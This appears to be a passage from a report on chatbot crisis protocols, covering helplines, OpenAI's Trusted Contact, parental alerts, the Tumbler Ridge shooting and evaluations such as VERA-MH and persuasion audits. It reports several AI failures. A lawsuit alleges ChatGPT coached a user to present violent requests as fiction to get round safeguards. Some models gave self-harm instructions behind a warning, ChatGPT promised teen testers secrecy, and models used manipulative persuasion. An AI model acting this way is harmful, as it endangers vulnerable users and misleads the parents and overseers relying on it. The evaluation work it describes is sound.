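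Hotlines may struggle to keep up with referrals from chatbots. The Dutch helpline handled about 151,000 calls and chats in 2022, or roughly 2,900 a week. Suppose that five million people in the Netherlands use ChatGPT each week and that 0.15% of them, or 7,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the same rate OpenAI found among its users generally. If one in five accepted a handoff, the helpline would get 1,500 extra conversations a week, an increase of about half.

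In the United States, the 988 crisis line already has long-term funding problems, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths* (2026). Data on how the line operates in each state are also limited, as *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* notes, which makes it hard to tell which states could take more callers. A chatbot operator that sends many users to a public hotline should probably help pay for it.

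Crisis services are also limited in the hours, languages and countries they cover. A chatbot can talk at any hour in dozens of languages, but a counsellor works shifts and may speak only one or two. Koko chose which services to show according to the user's country and problem. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that ChatGPT will suggest local helplines when the user's location is known. A traveller, or someone using a VPN, may still get a number for the wrong country. Where there is no hotline, the chatbot can give the local emergency number and ask whether anyone nearby could come over.

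### A contact the user has chosen

A friend speaks the user's language, charges nothing and may live nearby. *A Systematic Assessment of Smartphone Tools for Suicide Prevention*, a 2016 review, found several apps that let people nominate supporters and reach them easily in a crisis, but the user had to initiate contact.

With Trusted Contact, which ChatGPT began offering in May 2026, OpenAI can send the message itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

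1. An adult with a personal account opens the settings and names one other adult. The feature is off unless the user does this.
2. The chosen person gets an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user can ask someone else.
3. Software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. If it flags one, ChatGPT tells the user that their contact may be notified. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin. OpenAI says that no conversation goes to human review without this notice.
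5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
6. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. The message names the user, gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in. It includes no quotations or transcripts.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

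Both people have agreed to the arrangement, and the notice in step 4 gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, which is better than having a worried friend turn up unannounced. But the notice also warns a user who doesn't want to be stopped, and who might then remove the contact or tell them it was a misunderstanding.

The alert's lack of detail can also delay help. A friend who knows only that suicide "came up" can't tell a passing remark from a plan for tonight, and may wait until morning to call. An hour is far too long if the user has already taken an overdose, and the one permitted contact may be asleep or on a plane. OpenAI warns that the feature isn't an emergency service.

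OpenAI justifies the feature with research finding that social connection protects people against suicide. This makes it plausible that alerting a friend would help, but the alert itself still needs testing. *Acceptability and Feasibility of “Village,” a Digital Communication App for Young People* (Thabrew, Kumar and Steadman, 2023) describes a New Zealand pilot of a related idea, an app through which distressed young people could get support from family and friends. As the title indicates, the pilot mainly examined whether people would accept the app and whether a larger trial was practical, not whether the app prevented suicide.

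Trusted Contact can't help people who have never heard of it. In September 2026, NPR reported that one of its journalists, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had received no notice of the feature. When a colleague opened a new account, the sign-up process didn't mention it. She then asked ChatGPT about the feature, and the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't yet cover voice conversations, although OpenAI was working on that. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. She described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

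A crisis is a bad time to set up the feature, because the invited person may take days to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency.

Other clinicians had mixed views. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Members of the peer support groups she runs for people with suicidal thoughts had said in focus groups that they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may not want to name anyone. A chatbot can't replace a clinician who helps them work out whom to trust, but she still saw the feature as another opportunity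 for human support.

The feature therefore seems likely to help people who have someone to turn to and already know that talking helps, but to miss many of the most isolated people. Asking every new user to name a contact would at least reach those who have a suitable friend but don't know about the setting.

### Parents

ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in autumn 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's but not read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI can't notify a parent whose account isn't linked, and the alerts have also failed to arrive in tests.

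A parent can do things that a hotline can't, such as lock away the medicines, sit up all night or drive the child to a hospital. Spahn and colleagues count limiting access to the means of suicide among the measures with robust evidence. This is probably the best argument for alerting someone in the same house, although it doesn't show that a message from a chatbot company leads parents to limit that access.

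The worst case is a child whose parent is the reason for the crisis. Among Koko users who confirmed they were in crisis, about 3% named abuse as their most troubling problem. If the same share held for teenagers with linked accounts, about 320 of every 10,000 alerts would involve a teenager who named abuse. The number in crisis because of a parent could be lower, because the abuser may be a partner or classmate, or higher, because a child who is suicidal after years of beatings might have named suicide as the main problem.

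Leaving out the transcript doesn't make the alert safe in such a home. The parent still learns that the child has been talking about their distress, and may demand to see the chat, punish the child or take away the phone the child could have used to call for help. A teenager who is afraid to come out as gay may have to explain why they were upset.

Human reviewers can reduce this danger by looking for signs of violence at home before they send an alert. If they find any, a child-protection helpline may be a better first contact than the parent. But reviewers can be wrong. A teenager who writes "my dad will kill me" after failing an exam is usually not describing abuse, and withholding the alert could keep a loving father from helping. An operator could let the family name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, though an abusive parent may well refuse to name one.

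### The police and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, automated software detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who come back. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public.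 The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

The parties dispute who made the decision in June. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leadership refused its review team's recommendation to tell the RCMP (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges in another lawsuit that the recommendation was rejected twice, partly out of concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies those motives and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved. No court has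 ruled on the allegations, and a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case is due in February 2027.

The two sides also describe the conversations differently. Stacey's complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent requests as fiction to get round its safeguards, and that it discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning with her. OpenAI replies that the model declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help in more than 500 messages. On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs, except material such as tactical advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. Their release should let outsiders judge how clear the warning signs were.

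OpenAI has since apologised and says it has changed its rule. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Under the looser criteria described earlier, a user need not have mentioned a target, weapon and time for OpenAI to alert the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the June account under these criteria, and promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users.

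According to the letter, OpenAI worked with experts on the new criteria "several months ago", so it may have lowered its reporting threshold before the shooting. If so, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned might have brought Van Rootselaar's to police attention in time. An operator that lowers its threshold should review recent cases it closed under the old one.

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but the police would have needed to find grounds to act, and then to keep her from getting or using a gun for eight months. We also can't judge the old threshold fairly from the one account that ended in a massacre without knowing how many other banned accounts looked just as alarming but led to no violence.

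### What a police visit can do

When someone may be about to die by suicide, a police referral usually means a welfare check, in which officers go to the person's home to see whether they are safe. This may be the only way to reach someone who has lost consciousness, because officers can break down a door and call an ambulance. The check can't help if the operator doesn't know where the person is.

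Evidence on how often welfare checks save lives is hard to find. Spahn and colleagues' review, which focuses on easily accessible help, includes no studies of welfare checks. Counting the people police found alive wouldn't show how many lives the checks saved, because some would have survived anyway.

The possible harms are easier to describe. Officers may frighten the person or take them to hospital against their will, and where police carry guns, a tense encounter can end in a shooting. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article critical of the company by the law firm Edelson. That worry is reasonable in the case of a 15-year-old who has written that she wishes she were dead but has no intention of acting on it, even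 though it sounds like a weak excuse after eight deaths.

Crisis-line counsellors can question callers directly, and according to Koko's message to its users, fewer than 1% of cases lead to an active rescue by police or other emergency services. With that as a rough benchmark, sending police to even 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week would mean about 12,000 visits a week. Many would be unnecessary unless reviewers were very good at telling who was in immediate danger.

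OpenAI's published rule on police referrals covers only harm to others. For people who are a danger to themselves, the strongest step the company describes is alerting a parent or trusted contact. An adult who lives alone and hasn't named a contact must therefore call for help themselves. This policy avoids thousands of frightening police visits, but it makes no exception for the rare user who says they have taken an overdose, gives an address and then stops replying. Calling an ambulance seems easy to justify in that case.

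### Will people stop confiding?

Many people talk to a chatbot because nobody else is listening. Oduro reports that researchers at the institute Data & Society repeatedly heard that chatbots serve as private places to voice shame and grief. If users learn that a conversation could bring a parent or police officer to the door, they may keep quiet about suicide or move to a chatbot that doesn't detect crises. The operator would then be unable to offer them even a hotline number.

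The evidence is indirect, but it suggests the worry is realistic. Among the Koko users who were reluctant to contact a crisis service, 42.5% said they didn't want the police called. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Still, the fear hadn't kept these people completely silent, since they had posted on Koko or called a hotline. In the Dutch trial, where the helpline was anonymous, the most common reason for not contacting it was the belief that one's problems weren't serious enough.

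Consent probably makes a large difference. People in Whiteside's focus groups wanted to be able to name a contact, and someone who has chosen their sister to receive an alert has much less reason to feel betrayed when she calls. The objection is stronger for alerts to parents, and strongest for police referrals, because the user may have had no say in either.

Publishing the threshold for contacting the police and the number of referrals would let users see how rare they are. Koko tried something similar by including a figure of under 1% in its menu, though Jaroszewski and colleagues couldn't tell whether that message or another part of the intervention made the difference. An operator that said little about when it contacts the police would avoid the problem only until the first user described a surprise visit online, and people might then imagine that such visits were common. O'Leary's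 letter commits OpenAI to working with Canada on transparency about its reports to police.

A large operator could measure how knowing about its alerts affects users' willingness to confide. It could show a prominent explanation of the alerts to a random half of its users, leave the other half with the usual help pages, and compare how many people in each half mention suicidal thoughts. Since both halves would be equally likely to be in crisis, fewer mentions in the informed half would mean that people were holding back or leaving. With a million users in each half and OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 1,500 people per half would normally show explicit signs in a given week, which is enough to distinguish a 10% fall from chance.

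## How well do crisis protocols perform when tested?

Researchers test how chatbots handle emergencies by simulating them. They can send a model a fixed list of messages, have a second model play a person at risk, or open accounts on the live product and pose as users. Fixed messages are the easiest to repeat, but only a test of the live product can show whether an alert goes out.

### Fixed messages

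*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public collections of counselling transcripts, support-forum posts and artificial conversations. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, first labelled each message as one of six kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risky behaviour) or as "no crisis". Each model then answered every message three times, without seeing any earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped to write.

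| Model | Average rating | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.3% | At most 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The figures for all messages make the chatbots look safer in a crisis than they are, because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Grok's 2.8% amounts to about 171 harmful replies. About 154 of those were replies to messages about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or risky behaviour, which made up about a quarter of the test. On the 813 crisis messages alone, Grok's rate of harmful replies could be as high as 7%.

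The average rating also doesn't distinguish useless replies from dangerous ones. GPT-4o mini has the lowest average but fewer harmful replies than Grok or Llama. It often apologized to people in distress, said it couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. The judge typically gave this a 3. Grok was more likely to give a good answer or a terrible one, and the terrible ones matter far more for someone in danger.

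Many of the worst replies from Grok and Llama opened with a short warning or a suggestion to contact a professional, but then gave the harmful instructions. A test that only checked whether a reply mentioned professional help would have passed some of them.

All five models had trouble when people asked for information without saying why. In one example, the user asked how to cause ringing in someone's ears. GPT-4o mini had classed the message as violent thoughts, and Llama cautioned against harming anyone before explaining how to cause the ringing. The user might have been planning an assault or writing a school report on hearing, and it's impossible to tell which from one message. This is partly a weakness of the test, because in a real conversation the chatbot could have asked why the user wanted to know.

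Using a model as the judge makes it possible to rate 30,000 replies, but adds errors. On a sample, two human experts' ratings were within one point of each other 95% of the time, while GPT-4o mini's were within one point of the experts' 84% of the time. GPT-4o mini also rated its own replies, which could have biased the results, though it gave them the lowest average rating. Sorting the messages was hard even for people. When one expert labeled a message an anxiety crisis, another labeled it no crisis about half the time.

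Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small and cheap. They sent the messages directly to the models, so the results don't show how a finished app with its own instructions, classifiers and crisis banners would respond.

*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, August 2025) came closer to what users see. The researchers gave 29 chatbots a series of messages that signalled a growing risk of suicide, based on a standard clinical questionnaire. None met the criteria for an adequate response, 15 met a looser standard, and 14 met neither. The chatbots often gave no emergency contact details or misunderstood the context.

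The two studies don't really conflict, although these results look much worse than average ratings above 4.5. One study averages ratings of single replies, mostly to people who weren't in crisis. The other grades a chatbot pass or fail on how it handles one worsening emergency, which is closer to what a worried relative would want to know.

### A model that plays the person at risk

A fixed list of messages can't react to what the chatbot says. Real users change the subject, deny that anything is wrong, or mention in the fifteenth message that they have been giving their things away. VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, is a free, automated test that tries to reproduce this. Staff at Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it with outside advice. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe three stages:

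1. A model plays 100 invented people, called personas, in two conversations each with the chatbot. The conversations last up to 30 turns. Thirty personas are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they talk about suicide.
2. A second model, the judge, reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. In each of these five areas, the judge starts with the most serious faults and stops at the first one it finds, which determines the rating.
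3. Software combines the ratings. For each area, it reports how many conversations were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", and in how many the area wasn't relevant.

Testing one model cost about $220 in May 2026, so a developer could easily afford to do it before every release.

Belli and colleagues ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They report 20 percentages for each model instead of one combined score. They admit this makes the models harder to compare, but a single score could hide a serious fault. A chatbot that always detects danger but never mentions a hotline might get the same score as one that is a bit clumsy throughout.

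Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of VERA-MH against human judgement in 2026. Ten personas held 90 conversations, a third each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. They put 24% of their ratings in the worst category. For all three chatbots together, these were some of the reasons:

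| Serious fault | Share of clinicians' ratings in that area |
|---|---|
| Didn't notice signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Didn't ask whether the user was suicidal or safe | 53% |
| Didn't name a valid crisis service open at all hours | 15% |
| Didn't encourage both professional help and a trusted person | 10% |
| Diagnosed the user with a specific condition | 10% |
| Shared information about possible suicide methods | 4% |

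The chatbots nearly always detected that something was wrong, but about half the time they did not ask the obvious question. A test that checked only whether they gave a hotline number would have missed this failure, which seems easy to fix.

GPT-4o did well overall as the judge. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82 as judges.

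But the judges were less reliable on the most serious cases. The clinicians' majority found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and each of the four judges agreed on only 82 to 90 of these, missing between 15% and 23%. Judges were also sometimes too harsh. Across all its ratings, GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' majority exactly as often as it was more lenient, so its totals may be about right even though it misses some dangerous replies. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining the results of several judges.

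The judge's accuracy may also depend on the chatbot. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. These figures are rough because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but they suggest that a small difference between two chatbots' scores could come from the judge.

The clinicians aren't a perfect standard either. They disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. The most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because the scoring rules let a different answer to a single question move a conversation from the best category to the worst. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring, so outsiders might agree less.

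The simulated users were the weakest part. The clinicians rated how realistically they communicated at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and some complained that the simulated users repeated themselves. The developers have since given them a memory of what they've already said. How openly a persona talked about suicide matched the instructions in only 37% of ratings. A useful test needs many personas who barely hint at suicidal thoughts, because they are the hardest to recognise, and the developers can't yet be sure of producing them. The version the clinicians checked also had no personas under 18.

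VERA-MH scores only the text the model writes, not pop-ups or human review. The crisis banner on Claude.ai would not raise Claude's score, and a chatbot could get the highest score even if its operator had no way of alerting anyone. The 100 personas are public, so a developer could train a model to do well with those personas in particular.

The test also does not measure how a chatbot treats ordinary users. Nine in ten personas are at some risk of suicide, whereas about one in 670 weekly ChatGPT users shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot that asked everyone about suicide would be very annoying in practice, but it would lose marks mainly with the ten personas who are not at risk.

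### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

The Youth AI Safety Institute, whose testers also tried to make ChatGPT recognise their age, was able to compare ChatGPT's responses to teenagers before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It had already run a full set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it sent the same prompts from the same kinds of account once they had the new features. Altogether it tested more than 4,000 prompts.

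ChatGPT became more likely to encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, according to Fowler of the Institute. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that it also generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But among the prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that pointed the teenager to a specific health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%.

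The Institute also says that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch. It evidently accepts other kinds of referral besides hotlines, because ChatGPT would have missed about three in four if only hotlines counted. Advice to talk to a parent is a poor substitute when a psychiatrist thinks the message calls for a crisis service, though it may help a lonely teenager more than a phone number they won't call.

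Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall in hotline referrals. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a set of 450 prompts, 251 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. If the percentages are based on about 250 replies in each round, a difference of ten points or more would arise by chance about once in 80 attempts. It would arise somewhat more often if many of the prompts came from the same conversations, because replies within a conversation tend to be similar.

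It is much less clear that the teen version caused the fall. The Institute calls the launch a "natural experiment", but it compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. For example, OpenAI could have updated the underlying model or its crisis classifiers for all users in August. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. That would fit a small change with some other cause.

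Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have given the testers a comparison group. A similar fall in that group would have pointed to a change in ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so for a while only some teenagers had them. Comparing teenagers with and without the features in the same week would have been even better, because any general update would probably have affected both groups.

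Whatever OpenAI changed, ChatGPT named hotlines less often in these tests after the company had promised stronger protection, and that result matters more to a parent than the cause.

OpenAI disputes this finding. It told Fried that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of displays would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or talked about suicide, even if each of them was less likely to see a hotline. To answer the Institute, OpenAI would need to publish what share of the conversations that warranted a hotline included one, before and after the launch.

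### The missing alerts

The parental alerts did worse. Testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. One tester posed as a 13-year-old who had hurt herself before and wanted to do it again. Another wrote about needing a plan to end her life. Torney says ChatGPT also told testers it wouldn't tell anyone about the conversations. It shouldn't promise this to a child if the operator may contact a parent.

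The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. Tech Times UK mentions only two because it counts alerts from the 450 prompts, not from all the tests. One of those two concerned suicide and self-harm, and the other disordered eating. Neither was repeated when the sensitive conversations continued. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

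OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because the company first checks the parent's identity. This precaution is sensible, since an alert sent to the wrong adult could endanger a child. OpenAI says the delay happens only once and that it has committed to sending each later alert in less than an hour.

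The Institute learned of the delay only after its tests. It stands by its findings and says some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. That isn't quite conclusive, because "several hours" could be longer than three. Fowler says the testers also saw failures "well beyond that window". OpenAI could settle this by giving the exact time alerts became active on each test account.

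If the alerts were active on all the new accounts, a dozen or so missed conversations are enough to show a serious problem. A system that caught even half of such conversations would miss 13 in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. If the alerts were active on only two or three accounts, the result is much weaker evidence.

The delay may also explain the four alerts that did arrive, because accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had also had weeks to finish linking. The Institute's tests therefore don't cleanly separate the effect of a long history from the effect of an active link. A better test would link a new account, have the tester ask only about homework for several days, and then have them disclose a crisis for the first time, so that the delay couldn't explain a missing alert.

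Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parents needed to know about the gap in its alerts. A mother who links her account to her son's at 7 p.m. because she's worried about him may assume she'll be alerted if he writes about suicide at 9 p.m. The settings page should show her when the alerts are working.

The Institute's industry funding could influence its conclusions. ABC News reports that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders. The Institute judged ChatGPT harshly, although this funding would be expected to make it more lenient. Common Sense Media also campaigns to keep minors away from companion chatbots, which could make the Institute more critical. The most useful evidence would not require trusting either side, such as complete transcripts with the times at which the accounts were linked.

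### After the alert

The Institute's testers played both the child and the parent, so an alert counted as delivered when it reached a tester who was waiting for it. A real parent may be asleep or have muted ChatGPT's notifications. The other tests end at the chatbot's reply. None of them measures whether a message reached someone who could help, how soon that person acted, or what happened to the user.

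Losses at each step can add up. Suppose that software flags 80% of the teenagers in serious danger, reviewers pass on 90% of those cases, 60% of the parents see the alert within an hour, and half of those parents do something useful. Only about 22% of the teenagers would then get useful help this way. Flagging every teenager in danger would raise this to only 27%, while getting every parent to see the alert within an hour would raise it to 36%. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones.

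Researchers can't ethically leave people in danger to test a protocol, but operators could learn a good deal from the alerts they already send. They could record when the user wrote the message, when a reviewer approved the alert and when the parent or chosen contact opened it. A few days later, they could ask that person whether they had contacted the user and whether the alert had made things better or worse. Not everyone would reply, and those who did might not be typical, but outsiders could compare the results with research on crisis lines, which asks callers how they feel afterwards.

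OpenAI could start with its one-hour commitment, publishing the share of alerts that took longer than an hour and how late the slowest ones were. An average time would not be enough, because it could be 20 minutes even if some families heard nothing until morning.

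## How is a chatbot's power to persuade measured?

Researchers must decide which kinds of influence are a problem before auditing a chatbot's persuasion, because some influence is beneficial, such as talking a smoker into quitting.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence. Persuasion is rational if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken someone's ability to decide for themselves.

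Lying to change someone's mind is manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate without lying. Suppose a chatbot that sells home insurance writes, "A family on your street lost everything in a fire last year. Could you forgive yourself?" The fire may be real, but the chatbot is using guilt to rush the customer's decision.

Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional, which makes the definition hard to apply to a computer program. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output depends on the text's likely effect on the reader, so an auditor can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions.

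Many conversations mix the two kinds of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. An appeal to emotion can be either kind, because feelings can be relevant to a good decision. A chatbot that tells a smoker he might not live to see his children grow up is appealing to fear, but the danger is real. If the chatbot exaggerates the danger or keeps pressing after he has asked it to stop, the appeal starts to look like manipulation.

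Persuasion can do harm through its process, such as deceit or pressure, or through its outcome, such as a worse belief or choice. Even honest persuasion can cause harm, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues consider manipulation wrong in itself because it fails to respect the person's autonomy, even when the outcome is good, such as a client getting fitter after being shamed. Other considerations can outweigh that wrong.

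### Propensity and efficacy

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) turned this framework into an audit at Google DeepMind. The audit measures propensity, or how often manipulative techniques appear in a model's replies, as a proxy for harm in the process. It also measures efficacy, the change in people's beliefs and behaviour, as a proxy for harm in the outcome.

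An audit needs to measure both how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics and how many people it persuades, because one can be high while the other is low. A chatbot might try to make users feel guilty in every reply and convince nobody, while another might change many minds with a few well-chosen facts.

Efficacy measures change, harmful or not. A participant who gives up a false belief counts the same as one who adopts one. Efficacy also doesn't show whether manipulation or good argument caused the change, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy. Researchers can't ethically harm participants, so they use harmless substitutes, such as a choice between two invented food supplements. An auditor still has to judge whether a similar change outside the experiment would leave people worse off.

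### Counting attempts

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE), from the AI-safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often a model tries to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers give the model a statement and tell it to persuade the user to believe it. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions, such as "cake is better than pie", to conspiracy theories and calls for serious crimes.
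2. A second model plays a user who rejects the statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale.
3. The two models talk for three rounds.
4. A third model, the evaluator, reads the conversation and decides whether the latest message from the model under test is an attempt to persuade. Other software identifies refusals.

Each message counts as an attempt to persuade, a refusal or neither. If a model told to argue for a crime instead explains how the police investigate it, that message counts as neither. The score does not depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind.

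The same researchers explain this choice in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). An argument that fails with one listener may work on a more vulnerable one, and on topics such as terrorism, even a low success rate could be disastrous. Researchers also couldn't ethically measure success by having a model try to recruit volunteers to a terrorist group.

APE counts honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. It records an "attempt" even when a model argues that light travels faster than sound, so a high score is worrying only on harmful topics.

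Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the evaluator matched their majority label 84% of the time. The sample left out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and included extra examples of the rarer "no attempt" messages. In another check, five evaluators scored the same conversations on clearly harmful topics, and the share they counted as attempts ranged from 56% to 65%. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little if different evaluators scored them.

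Kowal and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly a model attempted to persuade. On a 100-level scale, the evaluator did hardly better than chance and chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. They settled for a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model attempted to persuade, so a single weak attempt scores the same as a sustained effort.

### Looking for manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues score techniques instead of attempts. Their judge, also a language model, checks each reply for eight manipulative cues:

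- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostility towards another group
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The propensity score is the share of replies that contain at least one of these.

Cues can appear in many conversations even when only a small share of replies contain one. If 8% of replies contained a cue and each conversation had ten replies, about 57% of conversations would contain at least one cue, assuming the cues were scattered at random. If they clustered in a few conversations, the share would be lower.

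The eight cues don't include a false statistic stated calmly, although the definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information. A fact-check can catch such a statistic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used one model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from chatbots' messages and another to search the web and rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample, these ratings correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

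The meaning of propensity also depends on the model's instructions. APE explicitly tells the model to persuade, so it measures whether the model would obey someone who wanted to misuse it. Akbulut and colleagues compare two sets of instructions. One tells the model to use manipulative cues. The other gives it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but doesn't mention the cues and tells it not to deceive anyone. If the model uses guilt or fear under the second set, it does so without being told to, though it has still been instructed to win the user over. Neither audit measures how often an ordinary chatbot would start persuading someone without such an instruction.

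### Why use simulated people?

Simulated people don't need to be recruited, paid or protected from harm, so a developer can use APE to test topics that would be unsafe to try on volunteers. A full run takes 10 to 30 minutes, which makes it easy to repeat for every new version of a model.

A simulated user's stated change of mind shows only what one language model writes after another has argued with it. A real person might be bored or suspicious, or might agree politely and soon forget the argument. Tests with simulated users can't establish how many people would change their minds, whether the change would last, or whether anyone would act on it.

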